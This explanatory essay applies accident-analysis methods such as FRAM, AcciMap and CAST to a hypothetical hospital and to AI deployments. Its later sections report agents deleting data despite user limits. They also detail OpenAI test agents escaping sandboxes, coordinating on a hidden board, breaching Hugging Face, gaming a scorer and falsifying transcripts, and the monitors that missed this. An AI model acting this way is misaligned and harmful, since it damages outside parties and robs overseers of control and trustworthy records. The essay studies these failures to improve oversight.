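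The delivery was also late for the other wards. To save time, two nurses there call the response team before examining their patients. The rule is to examine first, but nurses call first on most busy nights, and the team is usually free. Both patients turn out to be stable. The team reaches the deteriorating patient 35 minutes after the call instead of 10.

| | Notice alert | Reach and examine | Team arrives | Total |
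|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| Alert waits | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 minutes |
| Team is busy | 5 | 15 | 35 | 55 minutes |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 35 | 65 minutes |

Either delay alone leaves enough time, but together they exceed the limit by five minutes. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, after the way small, well-timed pushes build up a large swing. If each delay happened independently on one night in twenty, both would happen on one night in 400. But because the late delivery causes both, they can coincide on nearly one night in twenty.

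Telling nurses to answer alerts faster would bring back the wrong doses. The hospital could instead delay the 2:00 readings of stable patients when medicines are late, or stagger the deliveries so the wards are not all behind at once. The STPA control structure omits the pharmacy because the pharmacy gives no commands about alerts, so an analyst using that structure would be unlikely to find these remedies.

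The main difficulty with FRAM is deciding which connections to follow. With ten functions, each output could supply any of five aspects in nine other functions, which makes 450 possible connections. It is easy to pick out the ones that mattered after an accident, but beforehand the analyst depends on what people on the ward happen to mention or do. Ale and Slater describe adding probabilities to a FRAM model and running it faster than real time, so that rare combinations appear in simulation before they occur in practice. This requires data on how often ordinary work succeeds, which few organisations have.

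### Safety-II and Leveson's criticism

Hollnagel extended the idea behind FRAM into a general approach to safety management. *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) describes most current practice as Safety-I, which tries to minimise failures and looks for their causes when they occur, whereas Safety-II tries to make as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel argues that work usually succeeds because people adjust to conditions the rules didn't anticipate, and that the same adjustments occasionally lead to failure. He concludes that organisations should study everyday work as well as accidents, and help people adapt instead of trying to eliminate variation.

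Leveson rejects most of this. She first argues that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers have foreseen everything that could go wrong, but Leveson says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. She also says he gives almost no examples or citations, and confuses workplace safety with the safety of engineered products, which different people handle in different ways.

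She also considers Safety-II dangerous. She argues that resilience has to be built into the whole system, whereas Safety-II depends almost entirely on operators' behaviour. She associates this approach with industries that have many accidents and blame them on their workers. She calls it "a giant step backward", especially if it draws resources away from methods that work. But she allows that parts of it may be useful in limited ways, and notes that Hollnagel himself ends by recommending that organisations keep their existing practices alongside the new ones.

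Leveson's complaint about the straw man is largely fair as a description of engineers' beliefs. But a method can leave something out even if none of its users think it is complete. An FMEA has no row for a nurse who sensibly finishes giving a medicine before she answers an alert. Leveson has written that operators often prevent accidents by departing from procedures, so she and Hollnagel agree that adaptation matters, but they disagree about whether an organisation should rely on it or design the system so that people seldom need it.

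The Tempe crash supports both of them. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in late 2017 Uber rewarded the operator for her overall performance. An organisation that took such results as proof of safe work would have learned nothing, which supports Leveson's worry. But Uber also had recordings of ordinary trips. Somebody who watched them regularly, as Safety-II recommends, might well have found, months before anyone died, that operators were using their phones. Uber could then have redesigned the job, as Leveson would want.

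### Approving an agent's actions

As a safeguard, developers often have AI agents ask a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this puts oversight at the wrong level, because people assign a task and approve individual operations, but the harm comes from the outcome. A log could show 47 approvals without showing what outcome the operations were leading to.

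For example, suppose the hospital asks an agent to cut its storage costs, and an administrator approves each step. The agent moves patient records older than a year to a cheaper archive. It then cancels the backup of the old folder, which is now empty. Finally, it applies the archive's standard settings, which delete files after 90 days. Three months later, the hospital loses its only copy of the old records. The administrator never approved that, but there was no single request she clearly should have refused.

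Checking single steps more carefully would catch more errors within steps, but it would not address harmful combinations of steps. If each of 47 steps has a 1 percent chance of containing a harmful error that the reviewer overlooks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁷, or about 38 percent. A reviewer who caught every such error would reduce this chance to zero but could still approve the three storage steps, which are dangerous only in combination. Real reviewers are also prone to the complacency described earlier, and after 40 harmless requests they pay less attention to the forty-first.

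Not all of Huang's own cases fit the argument well. At Amazon, a coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody had authorised it to judge whether this was the right fix, so this case fits fairly well. But an agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives despite its user's explicit limits, and an email agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's messages after she told it to stop. In both cases, the users had stated what they wanted but nothing outside the agent enforced it, so approving outcomes instead of operations would not have helped them much.

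The hospital therefore needs two kinds of control. To catch bad combinations, the administrator should approve a description of the end state before the agent starts, such as "every record still exists in at least two places", and a separate program should check that the result matches before any change becomes permanent. To enforce limits, the hospital should set them in the storage system's permissions, where the agent can't lose or override them, and give the administrator a way to cut off the agent's access. Huang mentions a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should give agents only tasks whose outcomes can be verified automatically. This would exclude a lot of useful work, since few people can specify in advance what a good report or a tidy inbox looks like. For such tasks, the hospital can still limit how much the agent may delete or send, and keep deleted files for a month.

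A person who takes over from an agent in trouble faces a harder form of Bainbridge's problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some companies to let agents respond first when software breaks down, and to call an engineer only if the agents fail. He predicts that agents will sometimes make a fault worse before anybody steps in. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did about it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein agrees that agents may fix many routine faults. But engineers now practise on those faults, so a company that hands them to agents should have its engineers regularly handle some of them without the agents' help.

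## Tracing causes into the organisation

Suppose the hospital's managers drop one of the nurses' nightly rounds because the ward now has the alert, and a patient then gets worse unnoticed until morning. The nurses didn't choose to do fewer rounds, and the managers may have had little choice either if the government had just cut the hospital's budget. An investigator tracing the causes upward needs an account of how people so far from the ward can endanger a patient without meaning to. As before, the hospital's details and numbers are invented.

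### From the government to the ward

Jens Rasmussen first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Accident records led him to look beyond the machines to their operators, then to the managers who plan the operators' work, and finally to the law. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges the people involved in levels, with the government at the top. The government passes laws, which regulators and industry associations turn into rules. A company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn the policy into plans, and its staff carry out the plans on a process that can hurt people. Information should travel back up the levels through logs, incident reports and safety reviews.

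People at each level fill in details that those above could not know, and each level changes at its own speed. According to Rasmussen, American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule. The hospital's vendor retrains the classifier every quarter, so it would release 24 to 40 versions in that time. Because detailed rules take so long to write, regulators have turned to general duties, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards, which leave the details to each company. Rasmussen notes public concern that these duties are too loose and hard to enforce.

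Researchers usually study one level at a time, and those who study management often ignore what the organisation does. Rasmussen mentions a marine safety official who feared, after a Scandinavian ferry accident, that shipping would become less safe because banks and investors increasingly ran the ships. He recommends following one kind of hazard through every level, and his AcciMap diagrams do this for accidents. For H-1, a deteriorating patient going without treatment, the analyst would ask what each decision-maker wants to achieve, what they know about the ward, and what they have the power to change.

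### Migration toward the boundary

Rasmussen pictures everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, people have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overload. Both push the work toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen doesn't regard this migration as misconduct, because no set of instructions fits every situation and people always have to adapt. This is why civil servants can stage a strike by following all their rules.

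Backups hide the third boundary, because nothing visible happens when one of them weakens. In the original fault tree, which assumed independent misses, 2 percent of deteriorating patients get past both the classifier and the nurses' rounds. Suppose the managers drop a round to save money, which raises the nurses' misses from 10 to 20 percent. They calculate that 4 percent will now get past both, and they accept this. Meanwhile, the vendor responds to complaints about false alerts with a version that raises fewer of them but misses 30 percent of deteriorating patients instead of 20. The vendor still assumes that the nurses miss 10 percent, so it expects 3 percent to get past both. With both changes, the figure is 6 percent, three times the original, and nobody has approved it.

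The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after many decisions of this kind. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident includes extra equipment on the ship, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, the design of the berths, and pressure from managers to save time. Some of these made the ship less stable, and others changed how the crew docked. The people who made the decisions worked in separate departments and companies, and none could easily see the whole pattern.

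A safety campaign can push work back from the boundary, but only while it lasts. Engineers can widen the margin between normal work and the boundary, though people tend to use up the extra margin, as drivers may with better brakes. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to work near it. This is difficult with a classifier, because the hospital finds out how many patients the classifier misses only when clinicians review the records.

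Rasmussen supports his account with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Zeebrugge. They show that migration can end in an accident, but not how often it does, or how many organisations notice and reverse it. To help investigators study the process, Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* proposes standard models of how common flaws in safety culture develop over time.

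### Incubation and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters incubate, often for years, while people's beliefs about a system drift from its real state and they overlook or explain away the evidence. Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, described one way this happens in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

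Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned, so people at NASA and its contractor began to treat some damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Before the launch, a few engineers warned that the weather was colder than the rockets' design allowed for. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) report in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this helped persuade the decision-makers that the shuttle would survive even if the first seal failed. But when the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

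In migration, as Rasmussen describes it, work moves away from a safe standard, and an auditor who knows the standard could notice. Normalisation, in Vaughan's account, changes the standard itself, so everybody may be following the rules when the accident happens.

A period without harm does not prove that a practice is safe. Suppose dropping a round creates a 1 in 200 chance each night that a patient suffers lasting harm. The chance of 90 nights without harm is 0.995⁹⁰, or about 64 percent. After three months without harm, the managers would probably feel that they had been right, even though such a risk would harm nearly two patients a year on average.

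Organisations also accept many anomalies that are harmless, and NASA could not have launched anything if it had stopped for every one. Normalisation is much easier to recognise after a disaster. Beforehand, an analyst can ask whether people accept an anomaly because they have tested it and know why it happens, or only because it has never hurt anyone, which may just be luck.

### Organisations that seldom have accidents

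In the 1980s, a group at the University of California began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the group was drawn to organisations that ran risky operations under time pressure, changed who was in charge during emergencies, and at their best were "nearly error free". The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. Their main examples were air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers.

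Researchers credited the safety of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, to practices that included putting safety first, knowing the technology thoroughly, treating small problems as warnings, and using people as backups for one another. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft. In a crisis, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Karl Weick and others later summed up the approach in five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise.

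The research shows that these practices are compatible with a good safety record, but not that they cause one. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers chose the organisations for their good records. If the ten safest hospitals in a country discuss near misses every morning, the ten most dangerous may do so too, and researchers who visit only the safest won't find out.

The organisations also had unusual advantages. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The technology had changed slowly over about 75 years, and the crews understood it almost completely. By contrast, the hospital's vendor releases a new version every quarter and can't fully explain how any version works.

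Whether a sailor can safely be given authority to abort a landing also depends on the setting. On a carrier, aborting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, some pilots who broke off a landing came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots could not know about the conflict from the cockpit, so the airport had to change its procedures or layout. Leveson and colleagues conclude that front-line workers can decide safely only if they have information about the whole system or the design keeps their decisions from affecting the rest of it.

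Health care has since borrowed some of these ideas. In *Safety III*, Leveson contrasts her approach with high-reliability practices and notes that progress against preventable patient harm has been limited, outside a few areas, since 1999. The limited progress is weak evidence against the practices, because hospitals may have adopted the vocabulary without the staffing or authority that carriers had.

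### The dispute with Perrow

Perrow holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled, while high-reliability researchers hold that a well-run organisation can avoid them. Leveson and colleagues argue that neither side offers a way to settle the question. Evidence from aviation seems to support both sides, since planes still crash but crashes have long been in decline. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses with nuclear weapons, which readers can take as evidence either that luck prevented a disaster or that the safeguards worked.

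The two sides also disagree about redundancy. Perrow warns that backups add complexity, whereas the high-reliability researchers count them among the aircraft carriers' strengths. Leveson and colleagues argue that each side is right about a different kind of system. A backup helps when parts fail at random and the system is loosely coupled, but it doesn't help against a design error, because the backup may share it.

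Their main criticism is that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages a system, which leaves out accidents in which every part works. High-reliability researchers write about a "culture of reliability", as if reliable people and parts were enough to prevent accidents. But an aircraft carrier that landed planes only in perfect weather would be safer and less reliable at training pilots for combat.

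This criticism applies to the wording of both theories, but it weakens the high-reliability research less than it may seem to. The researchers selected organisations by their safety records, so they were studying safety whatever they called it. The lack of a comparison group and the unusual settings are more serious problems.

### Six lessons for AI developers

Kroll and colleagues apply this literature to AI. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and, for each, describe how the same fault appears among companies that develop AI.

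| Lesson | Past case | Sign at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge about maintenance at Three Mile Island was fragmented | Staff treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker to support its use in the 737 MAX, despite key differences | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
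| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion | Customers depend on unfinished versions |
| Bad news doesn't travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test gave a worrying result | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components don't make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators and equipment worked largely as expected | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
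| Responsibility moves down to operators | The pilots of Air France flight 447 took the blame for a crash that also involved automation | Users or contractors take the blame as the "human in the loop" |

The bank's case shows how an organisation can lose a warning without anyone hiding a document. Its risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions behind this result. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

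The lessons are plausible, but the disasters are weaker evidence for them than the table suggests. Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, just as the high-reliability researchers chose organisations that did well. A list of disasters can't show whether constant rushing makes them more likely, because it doesn't show how many companies rush. Suppose 1,000 companies had ten disasters, eight of them at companies that were always in a rush. If 800 of the companies rush, 1 percent of them had a disaster, and so did 1 percent of the other 200, so rushing made no difference. If only 400 rush, the rates are 2 percent for those companies and 0.3 percent for the rest.

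Individual cases are also open to different readings. Chernobyl illustrates three of the six lessons. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no specific departure from procedure there, whereas Perrow blames large and avoidable mistakes. The Navy never established why the Scorpion sank in 1968, so nobody can say whether the missing work would have saved it.

Applying these lessons to AI companies requires separate evidence. Kroll and colleagues cite some, such as testimony by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen that the company ignored its researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. But many entries in the last column describe an industry in general terms. A particular developer may give its safety reviewers a veto, and an analyst can find out only by examining that developer, so the lessons are best used as a list of things to investigate.

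### Culture is not software

Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't respond to such a list by installing a better safety culture as it would an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate, but it doesn't make those actions happen. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but this will last only if the airline has decided in advance to accept the resulting delays and costs.

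The evidence for particular practices is mixed, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or others saw it as a formality. Research on psychological safety, the ability to admit mistakes and raise concerns without fear, has measured productivity and profit more often than accidents. Many developers now write standard documents about their models and datasets, but few researchers have examined whether these improve safety. The evidence is better for some kinds of team training, which help people overcome barriers of rank and share an understanding of the situation.

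### Error budgets

Kroll and colleagues find a more hopeful precedent in the software industry itself. Site reliability engineering is the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Its central tool is the error budget, the amount of failure that a company agrees to tolerate over a period:

*error budget = (1 − target) × length of the period*

A service that has to be available 99.9 percent of the time has a downtime budget of about 43 minutes every 30 days (0.1 percent of 43,200 minutes). Developers can release new features until outages use up this budget. Releases then stop until the service is stable again.

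The standard textbook on the subject claims that the budget removes politics from disputes between developers and reliability engineers. Kroll and colleagues reply that the politics only happens earlier, when the company's leaders agree to the rule. Leaders can often still override it, but by custom doing so is difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants to delay a release can point to the leaders' commitment instead of having to win a new argument each time.

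An error budget would work well for the hospital's lost alerts. The software sends about 66 alerts a day, or 1,980 in 30 days, so a limit of 1 percent allows about 20 losses. Once the handsets have lost 20 alerts, the vendor may install only repairs for the rest of the 30 days. Nightly test alerts would reveal a fault within a day.

Missed patients are harder to manage with a budget. If 20 patients deteriorate each day and the contract allows the classifier to miss 15 percent of them, the budget would be 90 misses in 30 days. Clinicians might need weeks to count the misses, and the classifier could stay within the total while missing nearly every patient with a heart pump. Using a budget also means accepting some failures, while safety engineering tries to avoid all losses.

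The incentives also differ. A company loses money and customers when its online service goes down, so it has its own reasons to keep to the budget, but when the classifier misses a patient, most of the harm falls on the patient. Kroll and colleagues recognise this limit and say that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

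### What a single crash can support

Macrae instead studies one accident in detail, the 2018 crash in which Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. He collected 48 public reports, of which 18 came from the official investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled everything relevant in each report, grouped the labels into broader patterns, and compared these with existing theories. He found 24 patterns in five domains, which he calls SOTEC after their initials.

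| Domain | What it covers | An example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system affect one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a set of track tests |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and regulation | Arizona had no system for monitoring the safety of the tests |
| Technological | What the equipment can and can't do | The cars reportedly needed human help every one to three miles |
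| Epistemic | What people know and how they learn | Some near misses reportedly waited several days for a review |
| Cultural | Shared values, habits and assumptions | Leaders reportedly focused on how many miles the cars drove themselves |

The most useful pattern is learning lag, Macrae's term for when an organisation produces surprises faster than it can study them. Before Uber's fatal crash, one of its cars had driven on the pavement and another had nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane. According to press reports, a manager complained days before the crash that Uber had more cars than it could properly review, and recommended driving them no more than necessary. Macrae concludes that a company should limit its testing to what it can learn from.

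A single crash can show that such patterns exist and suggest how they reinforce one another, but not how common they are or which mattered most. Macrae calls the framework "necessarily provisional" and notes that some of the reporting is contested. He also had existing theories in mind when he labelled the reports, so the resemblance between his domains and those theories isn't independent confirmation.

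One fault can fit several of the 24 patterns. The software's one-second delay before emergency braking counts as a structural pattern because it made the danger worse, an organisational one because the operator got no warning, and a technological one because it smoothed the ride. The overlap helps an analyst who wants several views of the same decision, but adding up the patterns to score a company would count that decision three times.

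Macrae suggests that the framework also fits other cases, such as the 2010 stock market "flash crash". He picked these because they seemed to fit. A harder test would be to look for the same patterns at developers whose test cars had not killed anyone.

### Four things an analyst can check

An analyst can't observe a culture directly, but can check what an organisation does at the points where these accounts expect trouble.

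**Who can stop a release?** Press reports cited by Macrae say that Uber's staff could not ground the test cars over a safety concern, although letting staff do so was standard practice at other developers. The hospital should name somebody who can refuse a new version of the classifier without the vendor's consent. This is like the sailor's power to abort a landing, because the old version can usually stay in service. Switching off the alert is riskier because the nurses have come to rely on it, so the hospital needs a plan for extra rounds. The analyst should also ask when somebody last used the power to refuse a version and what happened to them. If nobody has refused any of the last twelve versions, the managers can rehearse a refusal with a version they know has failed its tests.

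Warnings can get lost between the people who notice a problem and the people who can fix it. Suppose a nurse notices that patients with lung disease get surprisingly low scores. She tells the ward manager, who tells the hospital's technicians, who tell the vendor's support desk, which tells the modelling team. If each of the four handovers has an 80 percent chance of passing the warning on intact, it reaches the modelling team intact 41 percent of the time. A direct channel to the modelling team would help, provided somebody is required to answer it. The analyst can trace the last few real warnings to find out how far each one got, how long it took, and whether anyone with the authority to act on it replied.

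The analyst should check whether anybody records near misses. At the hospital, a near miss might be a deteriorating patient who got no alert but whom a nurse noticed in time. A ward that reports none may be safe, or its nurses may have stopped reporting, so the analyst should compare the reports with a sample of patient records. The hospital also needs to review reports quickly. If nurses report five near misses a day and the hospital can review three, it will have a backlog of 60 after a month, and each new report will wait 20 days. The hospital then needs more reviewers or a smaller trial, since asking the nurses to report less would only hide the problem.

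Before the hospital sees a test result, it should write down what will happen if the system misses a threshold, who may override that consequence, and how they must justify doing so. The analyst can then compare the dates on which limits changed with the dates of the test results. At Bhopal, managers raised the threshold of a temperature alarm after switching off the refrigeration. If a test finds that 1.4 percent of alerts were lost, and a week later the hospital raises its limit from 1 to 1.5 percent, the analyst should ask what the managers learned in that week that made the higher limit safe.

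## Investigating an accident after it has happened

Managers rarely compare the dates of their tests and their limits until someone has been harmed. By then everyone knows the outcome, which makes it hard to judge the earlier decisions fairly. Two methods of investigation come from accident models described earlier. Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram of causes at every level from the government down, and Leveson's CAST examines an accident as a loss of control. Investigators who use either method still have to guard against hindsight bias and stopping too soon.

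### Hindsight, and where the questions stop

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Suppose a patient dies on the hospital's ward, and her record shows that her breathing rate rose from 16 to 22 breaths a minute over the three hours before anyone called for help. (The hospital's details are invented, as before.) If 40 patients show a similar rise on an ordinary night and only one of them gets worse, a nurse who saw it had good reason to carry on with her round. But the rise looks like an obvious warning to an investigator who knows that the patient died. The investigator has to read the other 39 records to learn that those patients did not get worse.

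The wording of a report can carry the same bias. "The nurse failed to recognise the deterioration" implies that she could have, and seems to leave nothing more to investigate. "The nurse saw a rate of 22, which on that ward usually follows a walk to the bathroom" prompts the reader to ask what else the handset could have shown her.

Hindsight also makes it easy to stop an investigation early, because an error that looks obvious also looks like a sufficient explanation. It is better to continue until the investigator can say why each person's decision made sense to that person. Where that is impossible, the investigator should record the reason, for example "the vendor would not let us interview its staff". An investigation can also trace causes too far back. If it attributes every missed patient to the national health budget, the hospital learns nothing it can act on.

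### AcciMap and the Cruise collision

An AcciMap has six levels: government; regulators and industry associations; company management; technical and operational management; the events and people at the scene; and the equipment and surroundings. The investigator places each contributing decision or event at its level, then draws arrows from causes to effects, keeping an arrow only if the effect would have been less likely without the cause.

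On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The entries below use findings from regulators and from two firms that Cruise hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

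| Level | Contribution to the dragging |
|---|---|
| Government | California divided authority over driverless taxis between two agencies |
| Regulators | They approved driverless service in the city and relied heavily on companies' own crash data |
| Company management | Cruise was expanding its service, with nobody in the cars |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after some collisions |
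| Events and people | The first driver hits the pedestrian; the taxi hits her, stops and pulls over |
| Equipment and surroundings | A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person |

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. A human driver who hits somebody can get out and look under the car before moving it, but the taxi moved before anyone had made an equivalent check. The recall doesn't address who approved a driverless service without such a check, so the investigator should ask this at the upper levels of the map.

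California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the company had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. None of this caused the woman's injuries, so it does not belong in a map of their causes. It belongs in a second map, whose outcome would be that Cruise ran the same cars for another three weeks.

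An AcciMap shows who contributed to an accident, but it gives the investigator no set way to work out what each person knew or was supposed to control.

### The five steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP, Leveson's control model, to an accident that has already happened.

1. Collect the basic information. The investigator sets the system's boundary, names the losses, the hazard and the safety constraints, and lists the events without blaming anyone. Beside each event go the questions that it raises.
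2. Draw the control structure as it was at the time, including every control that should have prevented the hazard.
3. Examine each controller. The investigator asks what it was responsible for, how it contributed, what its process model was, and what made that model seem right.
4. Look across the whole structure for weaknesses that no single controller explains, such as poor communication, conflicting goals or gradual change.
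5. Recommend improvements, give each one an owner, and arrange feedback that will show whether it works.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software security flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, but most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release.

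OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one is from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Their investigation concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, so what follows about OpenAI's staff and its training relies on OpenAI's own account.

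| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through a shared service and reached the internet | A team noticed both |
| 27 June | Set off an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Had gained administrator access to the shared service and overloaded it | Took the service offline and closed the known routes |
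| 7–8 July | Resumed exchanging notes and reached the internet again | Restarted the cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems | Had not yet noticed |
| 19–20 July | Gained wider access inside OpenAI | Followed up an alert, began stopping the test and made the connection to Hugging Face |

In the first step of CAST, the loss is the breach, in which the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. The hazard is that an agent under test can act on systems outside the test. This hazard leads to two safety constraints: agents must not be able to act on outside systems, and if they do, staff must find out and stop them before anyone comes to harm. OpenAI had 46 days to meet the second constraint, from the agents' first successful internet access on 26 May to 11 July.

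### What each controller knew

The leaders who ran the response on 5 July had to make the shared service safe before testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the agents' message board and the significance of their communicating "were not apparent" to these leaders, although one team had seen the board in late May and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. The leaders' process model was of a service with security holes, so they closed the holes, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Those repairs suited that problem but did not stop the agents from looking for a way out, and the board was back about a day after testing resumed.

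The advice on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to explain. ExploitGym is designed to make agents attack software, so the attack may have looked like a normal part of the test. That is a guess, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and handled the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The description is accurate, but an investigator judging how clear the warnings were in May would need to know how many other odd observations staff made that month and how many of those turned out to be unimportant.

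OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. The company estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate after tuning its monitoring techniques to the behaviour in this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how early the system would detect the next one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the run.

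The people who prepared the evaluation controlled its tasks. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that ExploitGym's makers suspected that a few of them were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

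The agents had a faulty process model as well. Early on, they worked out how to produce valid answers without completing the tasks. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and they went on to attack Hugging Face partly because of this. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

In the logs of earlier training runs, OpenAI found cases where an agent got round the limits of its environment and received a reward for the result. One agent, told to rebuild a program without seeing the original, got hold of the original and copied it. The reward depended only on the outcome, so training reinforced the method too. Such probing increased over one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident. A stronger claim would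 require retraining a model without those episodes and comparing the two.

The sandboxes all installed software through the same internal service, many with the same credential, and that service was connected to the internet. The barriers separating the agents from each other and from the internet therefore both depended on this one service, much as the hospital's alerts and pagers depend on one network.

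### Across the structure, and what to change

The fourth step of CAST reveals a conflict that no single controller created. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had to switch off some safeguards, which made the remaining ones more important, but its monitoring covered ordinary coding work better than it covered this test. The agents also changed with each training run, while the sandbox was still based on older assumptions about what they could do. Staff treated the warning signs as security faults to fix one at a time, although they were also evidence of how the models behaved.

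OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must be told of a concern, who can stop a run and who may approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This reverses the situation in June, when someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

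CAST's last step includes having people check that such repairs work, preferably people who did not design them. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way soon took part, although agents described the activity in their written reasoning as outside their task and unethical. OpenAI also quotes some agents that refused.

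The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says that searching for solutions online was a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' concern with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would not remove a reason to study the scorer.

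OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues also seem to disagree about whether the evidence is reliable. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of them, apparently to fool the automatic scorer. The two statements may be about different records, and an investigator would have to check this before relying on either.

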